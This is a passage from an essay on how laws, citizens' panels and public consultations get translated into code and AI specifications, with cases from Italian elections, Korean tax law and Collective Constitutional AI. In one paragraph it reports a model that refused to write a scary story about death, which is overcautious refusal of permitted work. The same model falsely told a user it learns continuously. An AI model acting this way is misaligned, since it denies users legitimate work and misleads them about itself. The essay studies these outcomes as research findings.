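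For vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", the coders put an asterisk in the term's description to mark that a human has to interpret it. The logic doesn't use the descriptions, so someone has to enter "true" or "false" for each of these terms.

### A speed limit and 52 programs

Programs written to enforce the same speed limits can produce very different results, even though a speed limit seems much easier to code than copyright. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted violations and issued tickets. They all had the same legal limits and the same speed data, recorded by a sensor in a car during an hour-long commute. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, the results ranged from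 no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a continuous run of them is a single one, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the news site Slashdot. If the sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes slightly above the limit could mean one ticket or 600. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports another choice, between the letter of the law, which punishes every violation, and its intent, which tolerates small ones. One group worked from a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its programs still differed from one another, though less than the other programs did.

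Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes on condition that she could add a secret exception for herself. Their reluctance makes sense, because speed limits have always relied on police officers who stop some drivers and ignore others. Legislators probably had that discretion in mind when they set the limits and fines. The legal text doesn't mention it, so a programmer can translate every word correctly and still lose part of what people had accepted.

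*When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds ambiguities in another law that authorities can enforce automatically, a road transport regulation that relies on tachographs, which record how long truck drivers drive. Numerical data evidently isn't enough to make a law ready for a computer to apply.

### An election law with no order of operations

Italy elects 245 of the 400 members of its Chamber of Deputies by proportional representation in 27 constituencies. Officials first work out how many of these seats each party or coalition gets nationally. A clause of the election law, Article 83(1)(h), then determines where those seats go. In each constituency:

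1. Each party's share of the votes entitles it to a number of seats, such as 3.6. It gets the whole number, 3.
2. The leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders, such as 0.6.
3. A party that already has its national total gets no leftover seats.

Whether a party has reached its national total depends on the seats it has won elsewhere, but the clause doesn't specify the order in which officials should take these steps across constituencies. The computer scientist Silvia Crafa had identified three readings of the clause, and Coppola ran all three on the votes from the 2022 election.

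- The sequential reading completes all the steps in one constituency before starting on the next.
- The two-pass reading hands out the whole-number seats everywhere, then goes through the constituencies again to distribute the leftovers, checking the national totals as it goes.
- Officials in practice also start with the whole-number seats everywhere. They exclude only parties that have reached their total by then and distribute all the leftovers at once. A party that ends up with too many seats gives back those it won with its smallest remainders, which the law provides for.

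Suppose two parties, Red and Blue, are each one seat short of their national totals, and two constituencies, North and South, have one leftover seat each. Red has the larger remainder in both, by 0.6 to 0.4 in North and 0.7 to 0.3 in South.

| Reading | North's seat | South's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, starting in North | Red | Blue |
| Sequential, starting in South | Blue | Red |
| Practice | Blue | Red |

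In practice, Red would get both seats at first and then give back the one in North, where its remainder is smaller. The order of the constituencies doesn't matter, and Coppola proves that this holds in general unless there are ties. Under the sequential reading, the starting point determines which Red candidate and which Blue candidate enter parliament.

Coppola checked the code by comparing its output with the official list of deputies. Under the reading of the law used in practice, the program assigned 389 of the 391 seats it covered to the same people as the list did. The other two are among four seats that the Chamber's election committee put under formal investigation in July 2025. For one of these seats, the official minutes contain two different sets of the deciding percentages.

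The sequential reading, which takes constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, replaces four of the actual deputies with four others. Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party, is among those who lose their seats. In Sardinia, the centre-left wins a seat with a remainder of 0.006, the smallest in the election, while the Five Star Movement's remainder of 0.678 wins none because the party is already over its total.

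Reversing the order swaps six deputies for six others. Coppola also tried 1,000 random orders, which produced 560 different outcomes. In 29% of them, one or two seats stayed empty because no party was entitled to them, and in another 9% the parties' totals changed. Only 74 orders produced Italy's actual parliament. Across 15 million orders, 140 people were elected under some orders but not others.

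The two-pass reading left two seats unassigned when the official order was used. In Sicily's second constituency, for example, the centre-right took one of the two leftover seats, but no party could take the other, because the centre-right had used up its remainder there and the other parties had reached their totals. An earlier Italian election law prescribed this method, which left seats unassigned in 1994, 1996 and 2001.

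These numbers don't mean that chance decided the 2022 result. No election office would process constituencies in random order, and the parties' totals are the same under the reading used in practice and under the sequential reading, whether it follows the official order or its reverse. Coppola also accepts that a lawyer might find only the current practice legally admissible, since the clause's provisions for returning surplus seats make little sense under the two-pass reading. But that conclusion rests on manuals, habit and legal argument, not on the text of the clause alone.

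Every word in the clause is clear. The three copyright coders agreed on their terms in a two-hour meeting, but an Italian team could agree on every term in Article 83 and still write programs that produce different winners. A lawyer is likely to miss the gap because each sentence is clear by itself. A programmer has to fill it to get the program to run, but may do so without noticing, since the most natural way to write the code is a loop that handles one constituency after another.

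Coppola cites an analysis of electronic vote counting in New South Wales, where the choice of how to formalize an ambiguous law changed the outcome of a council election. The law did not make clear which transfer of votes counts as the "last". The official specification contradicted itself on this point, and the certified software followed the defective version.

### Open texture

The Italian legislature could repair its clause with one sentence, but other gaps would reopen after any repair. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" to mean that no definition of an ordinary word covers every possible case. He distinguished this from vagueness, which a more precise definition can fix. A definition of "cat" may work for every cat so far and still not settle whether an animal is a cat if it looks like one but then grows to a gigantic size.

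H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart explains that legislators can't foresee every such case and that their aim was also unfinished. They wanted a quiet park but had never compared quiet with the pleasure of children in toy cars, because the question hadn't come up. Whoever decides whether the ban covers the toy car therefore also has to decide what the rule is for.

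A coder who defines "vehicle" makes this decision in advance, for cases nobody has seen. If the drone town had banned vehicles from its park in 1960, the coder would have to decide whether the ban covers a drone hovering 30 metres above the grass, and the records of the council's debate would contain no answer. Such definitions take up much of coded law. DAPRECO, a formal version of the European data protection law, contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules about what counts as what, according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

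Standards such as "reasonable" are harder still, because legislators often choose them in order to leave the decision to someone else. Australia's Copyright Act requires a court to consider whether a person took "any reasonable steps" to prevent an infringement. A coder can treat the phrase in several ways:

- List the steps that count, such as putting up a warning notice. The coder has then written a piece of law.
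- Ask the user to enter whether the steps were reasonable. The coder has then decided who judges, which could be a clerk or the accused person instead of a court.
- Leave the phrase out. The program then ignores something the act requires a court to consider.

Each of these is a legal decision that a programmer usually has no authority to make. Legislatures sometimes replace a standard with a number, as when a speed limit replaces a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, but legislators answer to voters for the number they choose. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly doubt the older idea that legal text can be translated literally into code, and treat coding as interpretation.

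*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) shows how the application of a legal standard can change over time. German hospitals need a minimum number of cases to be allowed to perform certain procedures. A hospital below the threshold can still qualify if it forecasts enough cases for the coming year and the health insurers have no "justified substantial doubts" about the forecast. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the threshold that qualified rose from 34% to 64%. A program that applied only the threshold would have rejected all of these hospitals, and one that reproduced the insurers' first-year judgements would have been badly wrong by the last year.

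### Gaps before the vote and courts after it

Supporters of coded law can accept much of this and still see it as a reason to code more laws. If programming a bill exposes a gap, legislators can close it before the law affects anyone. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while coding the rules. They also report that lawyers and programmers who worked together came to understand the original intent better.

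This argument is strong for gaps like the Italian one, which nobody seems to have wanted, but weaker for vague words. Ma and Wilson note that ambiguity in sentence structure is often accidental, while vague wording is often deliberate. Sometimes "reasonable" is the only word two parties can agree on, and a coder who asks for its exact meaning reopens the negotiation. That may be healthy, but the bill can also lose its majority as a result. Exposing a gap also doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair it. Italian officials had seen unfilled seats three times by 2001, and the current law, passed in 2017, still doesn't specify the order of operations.

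Supporters can also point out that a legal text can leave questions open, because judges settle them when disputes arise and their rulings guide later cases. The drone town has nobody in this role, and neither do most groups whose values end up in a specification. The critic gauntlet173 adds that people apply most laws without asking a judge. In this view, an agreed interpretation is authoritative enough, so coders should choose one and test whether their program follows it. That is sensible advice for the definition of "Parliament", on which everybody agrees, but it doesn't help much with "reasonable steps", because people discover that they disagree about it only when a case comes up.

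Australian courts also can't tell a coder beforehand which reading is correct because, as Witt and colleagues explain, judges can rule only on an actual dispute. A program applies its reading to everyone at once, so a mistake does far more damage before somebody appeals than a clerk's misreading would. In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, a system that matched data on welfare recipients contained legal errors, and the government demanded money from people who didn't owe it. It had issued hundreds of thousands of such debts by the time a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

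### Testing coded law against records

Coders can also test their programs on cases with known answers. Bae describes how Mlang, a compiler for the French income tax code, passed all 476 usable tests for 2018, which the tax administration's lawyers had written. Mlang starts from code that the administration had also written, so the tests show that the program reproduces the official calculation, but they would not detect an error if officials had misread the statute.

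Bae's own study compares a program written from Korean law with records that neither the coder nor the lawmaker wrote. The law classifies firms below certain size limits as small or medium enterprises, which brings tax and other benefits, and listed companies state their status in every annual report. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, each for one company in one year.

To determine whether a firm qualified in March 2017, the program needs at least five provisions from the statute, the government's decree, its annexes and its addenda. A coder who read only the main text would miss a 2014 addendum, which let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. When Bae added this provision to the program, agreement with the companies' statements rose from 83–86% to 89–90%.

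The records also provide evidence on how to read the addendum's second paragraph, which is disputed. After March 2018, firms that had relied on the addendum and were still too large either lost their status at once, under the stricter reading that Bae had adopted, or got three more years of grace. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements, and 130 of those (69%) fit the stricter one.

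This is better evidence than a coder's own test cases, but it only shows what happens in practice. The companies reported on themselves, and some may have misunderstood the law or preferred the answer that kept their benefits. Bae says the question remains open. A majority of 69% might even suggest that the text supports both readings. The Italian comparison has the same limit, since the 389 correct names show which procedure the officials followed, but not that the statute requires it.

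Checking a program against records is still a very good way to catch mistakes. Coppola's first version of the program had errors in two rules about moving seats between districts and in another about whose votes count in a division. Each error produced a pattern of wrong names, and the official minutes showed the correct rule. Few value specifications could be tested this way, because nobody has kept a record of thousands of past cases that people accept as correctly decided.

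### Language models as coders

Most law has not been translated into executable rules because the work is slow. Horner and colleagues mention reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They had eight language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, translate the complaints section of the Australian telecommunications code, and found the models' agreement with experts' versions promising.

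Under their scoring, a translation loses half its points if it leaves out any aspect of the text, because a model could otherwise do well by translating only the easy parts. In one example, the output had four rules about when a supplier may close a complaint, but no rule that forbids closing it otherwise. Models made the same mistake with the rule about manual overrides in engineering requirements. In other examples, models wrote "and" instead of "or", or turned a permission into an obligation, although the second error disappeared once the researchers improved the instructions. All eight models are now several generations old, so current ones probably do better.

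Finding the right version of the law is a separate difficulty. Bae shows that applying the previous year's rules changes the tax by 1% or more on half of a set of American returns, and also collects results from other researchers:

- In a 2026 test on French tax law, a standard retrieval system that fed provisions to a language model found the correct version 0% of the time.
- In another 2026 test, on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time a new civil code took effect, nine models strongly favoured the newer law, whether or not it applied.
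- In a 2025 study, models that had to work an amendment into a German statute got the new text exactly right in only half of the single steps.

More capable models won't necessarily fix the first of these, because a model can't apply a provision that it never receives.

Bae also had four language models write programs for the Korean rules, and varied the method for selecting the provisions they saw. No method was better across all four models. For three of them, the method designed to follow references between layers of law clearly led when Bae graded the programs against a reference program based on one reading of the law. The lead shrank when the companies' statements were the standard. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since the reference program matches only about 90% of the statements. But most studies of such translations grade them against the researchers' own labels or programs, so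 their scores partly measure whether a model shares the researchers' reading.

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), which turns legal provisions into Python code, presents the code as a structured abstraction of the text, not a full equivalent. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers translation by language models unsafe without verification. It proposes that models translate, formal systems verify and humans adjudicate. Verification can find contradictions in the code, but both readings of the Korean addendum are consistent, and so is the sequential reading of the Italian clause with a fixed order. Humans therefore need another way to find the cases that require their judgment. Bae, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) used a solver to find cases in which different models' translations of European provisions give different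 answers. A lawyer can decide such a case without reading any code.

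## From a group's verdict to a specification

A legislature's debate ends with a text that programmers can at least try to code. Citizens' panels and public consultations usually produce something looser, such as a report, a list of popular statements or a set of rankings with comments. Someone then has to turn this into a specification, and that person's choices can matter as much as the votes.

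### What a panel's report contains

The drone town's panel accepted night flights "if neighbours are properly consulted". Suppose the panel had 21 members and wrote a full report. The table shows how much of that report a constraint or a utility function could express.

| Part of the report | Constraint | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: allow night flights | Night flights are permitted | Night deliveries earn points |
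| Condition: if neighbours are properly consulted | Holds it, with a proxy for "properly consulted" | A penalty for flights without the proxy, which enough deliveries can outweigh |
| Reason: patients sometimes need medicine at night | No place for it | Only indirectly, as extra points for medicine |
| Majority: 15 to 6 | No place for it | Could serve as a weight, but a share of votes isn't a strength of preference |
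| Dissent: nobody should have to trade sleep for parcels | Only as a ban, which would cancel the recommendation | A small penalty, which allows the very trade the dissenters reject |

The 15 members in the majority may not even share a single reason that a specification could keep. Some may have thought of patients, others of moving noisy flights out of school hours, and others of a fee the operator would pay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on an outcome, or on a modest rule, without agreeing on the theory behind it. He considers such agreements useful because they let people with deep disagreements make decisions together.

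The agreement lasts until the theories differ on a case. If an operator wants to deliver pizza at night, the members who had patients in mind will probably object, and those who wanted quiet school hours may not. An official could take the question back to the panel, but the constraint in the table permits the delivery once the neighbours have been consulted, although the panel never discussed night deliveries.

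Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, connects Sunstein's view that judges reason by analogy with research on aligning AI through decided cases. The panel could record its verdicts on 50 flights, and a model would decide a new flight by comparing it with them. This preserves the panel's agreement without inventing a theory for it. But the model has to determine which similarities matter, and several rules may fit all 50 verdicts equally well. Caputo notes that judges in that position fall back on considerations such as justice and policy, which the panel had left open.

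### Majorities that contradict each other

Sometimes a group's verdicts can't all go into one specification, even if every member is consistent. Suppose three panellists have to decide whether the town should deploy drones at all. They agree that it should if the risk is low and the benefit is high, and not otherwise.

| | Risk is low | Benefit is high | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | yes | yes | yes |
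| Emil | yes | no | no |
| Farah | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. An engineer who enters the results as constraints gets "risk is low", "benefit is high", "deploy exactly when both hold" and "don't deploy", and no situation satisfies all four. A solver will report the contradiction, but removing any one of the four resolves it, so the solver's output doesn't determine which one the engineer should remove.

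The engineer could also miss the problem. If the panel writes "deploy only if both hold" in its report, a literal translation forbids deployment when either condition fails but doesn't require it when both hold. The constraints are then consistent, the drones stay grounded, and nobody learns that the group's stated reasons support the opposite decision.

There are two standard repairs:

- A premise-based procedure takes the majority view on each premise and derives the conclusion. The town deploys the drones, which overrides the two panellists who voted against deployment.
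- A conclusion-based procedure counts only the votes on deployment. The town doesn't deploy, and the specification loses the majority's views on risk and benefit.

Both repairs can hide what would change the decision. Suppose the operator fits parachutes to the drones and convinces Farah that the risk is low. She now accepts both premises, and the panel votes 2–1 to deploy. Neither record would have suggested this to the operator, because the conclusion-based one contains only a refusal and the premise-based one shows a majority that already considers the risk low. Only the individual answers show that one member's worry about safety is decisive.

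In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to simple majorities. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent result if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, counts everyone equally, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. The two repairs give up the last condition, because they treat premises and conclusions differently.

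Another idea is to pick the consistent position that overrides the fewest individual votes. In this example, Dora's, Emil's and Farah's positions tie, each overriding four of the nine votes in the table.

A higher threshold removes the contradiction. Suppose more than two thirds of a group accept each of three propositions. Fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member must accept all three. If that member is consistent, the propositions are too. But a higher threshold can also leave questions undecided. Every vote in the table is 2–1, which is exactly two thirds and so falls short, and the panel would have no verdict on risk, benefit or deployment.

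### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A threshold of this kind shaped the first large attempt to train a language model on public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) documents the process in unusual detail. The 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's.

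| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Participants submit statements and cast 38,252 votes | 1,127 statements |
| Researchers moderate | 275 statements |
| Researchers select the statements with the broadest support | 95 distinct ideas |
| Researchers merge and reword | 75 principles |

Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements, including duplicates, nonsense and insults. It also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. This content is inexpressible because the person who wrote it wanted the system to have a new power, which a principle for choosing between two responses can't provide.

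The researchers used the voting records to sort participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. They then multiplied the estimated share of agreement in one group by the share in the other to get a score they called group-aware consensus. A statement needed a score of 0.723 to be selected. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.74 and the statement is selected. If 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.71 and the statement is excluded, although its overall support is higher, at 88%. The measure is designed to give a dissenting group more influence than its size alone would.

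The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the top statements until they also had 95. They wanted to compare the two constitutions fairly and avoid surprises in training. Those are sensible reasons, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement a principle should have.

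A score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in both groups. This is above two thirds, so no three of the selected statements are likely to contradict each other outright, though this is only an estimate because most people voted on a small part of the list. The selection was again incomplete. It left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, both of which the researchers had supplied as examples to represent a range of views. The resulting constitution doesn't mention the question on which the groups disagreed, though users will still ask the model about it.

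Merging similar statements also lost detail. In the researchers' table, about 70 statements became 34. One was a request for balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum". Merging it with two similar statements produced a request for information that reflects all sides of a situation, with no mention of politics.

Rewording changed the logical form of nearly every statement. In Constitutional AI, the training method, a language model compares two responses according to a principle, so each principle had to begin with something like "Choose the response that". Another of the researchers' example statements was that the AI should *never* provide information unless it's very confident. The corresponding principle is to choose the response "least likely" to do so. If both responses are guesses, the original statement rules out both, but a model following the principle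 still chooses the more careful one. Only two of the 75 principles still contain an outright "do not".

The list also has implicit weights, because some topics get more principles than others. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that no idea would gain influence through repetition, and they mention weighting principles by consensus as an option they didn't take. But at least eight of the 75 principles concern truth or accuracy and only one mentions privacy, a ratio nobody voted on.

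The researchers left trade-offs between principles to the model, and this shows in some of its answers. Asked for a very scary story about death, it refused, apparently because one principle favours the "least scary" response. The participants who supported that statement may well have been thinking of threatening chatbots instead of ghost stories, but the statement was too short to specify this. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, it turned this preference into a false claim about itself, replying that it was designed to learn continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's own constitution said, more accurately, that it couldn't.

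*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees, and suggests tools from the theory of multi-winner voting, which is used to elect committees. Some multi-winner rules guarantee every large enough group a share of the seats. Under such a rule, the smaller opinion group, with 35% of the participants, could have chosen about a third of the principles, whereas group-aware consensus gives each group something close to a veto. Proportional lists would represent minorities better, but they could also contain contradictory principles, which a model would have to apply without the debate that a committee can hold before it acts.

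### OpenAI's comparison of a text with a crowd

OpenAI started from a finished document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the judgments of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who did not read it. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and scored and wrote grading criteria. GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time on average. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random guessing would have scored 50%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

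OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new text. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought GPT-5 Thinking's rankings closer to the participants'. This fits the text to how one model interprets it, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model could lead to different changes. In the other version, a researcher read the answers and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version had missed.

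OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, one change replaced the Spec's permission for "general persuasive political content" with permission for political content written for a broad audience, and added that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. Two other proposals had considerable support from participants. OpenAI rejected allowing political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of mass targeting, and deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

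OpenAI had a reason to depart from the participants' views here. The participants had judged single responses, and nobody had asked them to weigh a convincing leaflet against the danger of millions of personalised ones. But their view of that trade-off is therefore unknown, and OpenAI made the decision for them.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), preserves more of people's reasons for preferring a response by attaching explicit grading criteria from the crowd to each contested prompt. Scores based on these criteria also predict held-out rankings. But the criteria apply to one prompt at a time, and OpenAI concedes that inferring a general rule from comments on single conversations is inexact.

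### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that short statements are the wrong thing to collect, because two people who endorse "honesty" may mean different things by it. They had a chatbot based on GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer one of three contentious questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The chatbot asked people what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves and wrote the answers on a "values card", leaving out anything that mattered only as a means to something else.

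Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the second value ranked as wiser than the first in that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 of these rankings.

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the best value for a context. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, D also benefits from the first group's votes, though they never considered D. This assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. PageRank can bring out experience that a count of direct votes would miss. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the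 researchers counted direct votes.

The moral graph keeps information that the 75 principles lost. It preserves conditions because every link applies to a stated context, and a value that loses in one context stays in the graph and can win in another. But the links don't record how much wiser one value is than another, or how large the majority was. The researchers left out conflicts that couldn't be resolved, which occurred about 4% of the time, and ignored the links of one small cycle.

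More is lost in the interviews. One participant began by saying that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that it would be murder. After several questions about the participant's own decisions and feelings, the chatbot produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card doesn't mention the baby. Following it, ChatGPT would support a girl whose religion permits abortion, which the participant almost certainly didn't intend. Other participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" to be a wiser value, and it gives even more importance to the girl's own conscience.

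Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a success, since the interview got past an ideological statement to a value that other people can share. Participants whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that the process had captured what they cared about. But the card has no place for a claim about who would be harmed, even though such a claim is more than a slogan. Some of the agreement in the graph may therefore come from a format that turns claims about right and wrong into descriptions of what a person pays attention to. GPT-4's stories could also add to the agreement, because the prompts asked it to make each transition look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

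An optimiser can't yet use a moral graph. The researchers suggest looking up the highest-ranked value for a conversation's context, having people or a language model rate how well each response follows that value's card, and training on the ratings. Training on the ratings would produce a reward function again, and its scores would depend on how the rater read the card.

### Leaving the specification in ordinary language

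Developers could stop translating once the values are written in ordinary language, since a model interprets the text in the end anyway. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are both written this way. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Model Spec as covering background values as well as explicit rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, and removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

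A document of this kind can hold almost everything in a panel's report. It can keep the phrase "properly consulted" alongside the reason for the condition and a paragraph on what the six dissenters feared. If an operator sends a letter that nobody could understand, a model that has read the reason can conclude that the neighbours weren't properly consulted, which a formula that checks for the date on a letter can't do.

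In exchange, the developer gives up the ability to prove that the system meets its specification. A verifier can't show that a drone always respects "properly", because the word has no exact meaning to check against. The choices an engineer would have written down as thresholds and weights now happen inside the model, case by case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues criticize reward scores for fixing trade-offs while obscuring how they do so, and the same criticism applies here.

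How much the choice of reader matters is partly an empirical question. The Spec says that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI says that people could interpret this sentence in many ways that lead to different rankings, and that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. The 80% agreement therefore depends on both the text and the model that read it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on requests that set legitimate principles against each other, and found over 70,000 cases in which their behaviour diverged significantly. Companies train their models on different documents, so only part of this divergence is disagreement about the same clause. Newer models may apply a text more consistently, but their reading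 could still differ from the one the public had in mind.

Caputo compares models to judges, who also apply general words to cases that nobody foresaw. The comparison partly supports writing specifications in natural language. But people tolerate judicial interpretation partly because judges publish reasons, follow precedent and can be overruled on appeal, whereas a model isn't bound by how it read a clause before.

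### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that law works in prose, because law comes with procedures for interpretation, precedents and defined roles. A chatbot's constitution usually has none of these. If its principle is "be helpful to users" and a student asks for answers to a take-home exam, the model might supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. The principle doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity. When something goes wrong, developers add another sentence, and they can't predict how it will interact with the others.

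Edelman and colleagues find preferences just as inadequate, because a ranking doesn't show whether it comes from a considered value, social pressure or addiction. They propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is about, why people hold it and how it relates to other values. Such a model doesn't prescribe which values to have, much as a grammar doesn't prescribe what to say. It can restrict what counts as a value in four ways:

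- by its format or subject, as when a values card excludes mere means to an end
- by its connection to what people do, so that a norm counts only if a community practises or accepts it
- by its function, such as helping people with different interests live together
- by whether it improves on an earlier value, for instance by correcting an omission

For the drone town, a thick model might record that consultation matters because it lets neighbours influence a decision that affects their sleep. An unreadable letter would then fail as consultation because it doesn't give neighbours that influence, and the town could apply the same reasoning to a new delivery depot.

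The evidence for this approach is thin so far. Edelman and colleagues themselves call it mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their main worked example is the moral graph, whose three creators are also core contributors to the newer paper, so it isn't independent support. The approach is also open to their strongest objection to plain text, the lack of formal verification. A program can check that a moral graph contains no cycles, but the cards are written in prose, so a person or a model has to judge whether a response follows them. The structure still makes it easier than a list of slogans would to see which value a system applied and where that value came from.

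### Turning "acceptable risk" into a number

Some verdicts have to become numbers. If a panel says that drones may fly "at an acceptable risk", a verifier needs an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose five panellists each name the highest chance they would accept of a serious injury in the town in a given year: zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

| Rule for combining the answers | Limit |
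|---|---|
| Strictest answer | zero, so no drones |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average | about 1 in 4,500 |
| Most permissive answer | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is 22 times as permissive as the median, mostly because of one person's answer. The median is a better candidate for the group's view, because it beats any other limit in a majority vote if everyone prefers limits closer to their own. But someone has to choose the rule for combining answers, and anyone who chooses it after seeing them can choose the result. Markus Brill's team in ARIA's programme is working on such rules.

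Regulators usually choose such numbers without a panel. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It sets the tolerable limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. "Acceptable" therefore becomes a range of risks with a duty to reduce them, and a verifier can't check whether that duty has been met because it again depends on the word "reasonably".

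Under the median rule, the panellist who would accept no risk loses completely. A formula with a limit of 1 in 100,000 doesn't show that anyone objected. The minority may also be worse off than it appears from the limit, which applies to the whole town and doesn't control who bears the risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 spread evenly over 9,000 residents comes to about 1 in 900 million each. If every flight passes over the same 90 people, each of them bears 100 times as much, and the drones still meet the limit.

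Engineers can give these 90 people some protection by adding a separate limit for each street. This is easy to write as a constraint, and unlike a penalty, a constraint can't be outweighed by the convenience of the other 8,910 residents. But the panel's verdict of "acceptable risk" leaves unclear whether the limit applies to the town, the street or the person, so the engineers need to ask the panel before it disbands.

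## Checking a specification with the people it speaks for

Before the panel disbands, the engineers could also show its members the finished specification and ask whether it is right. That only works if people can tell when a specification is wrong. Experiments with simple games suggest that they often can't, even when they know how to read the formulas.

### Judging everything a formula allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people specifications written in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while keeping away from stationary red players. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and judged whether every plan the specification allowed would win. They could call it valid, or invalid either because no plan could satisfy it or because some plan it allowed would lose.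 Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward "valid", and most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, approving a bad specification is worse than doubting a good one, because the bad specification goes into use, while the good one only needs a second look.

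The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods did better, though the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an expert's assurance that a formula is fine is weaker evidence than it seems.

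Many researchers had assumed that people could read such specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability. Three of the papers cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

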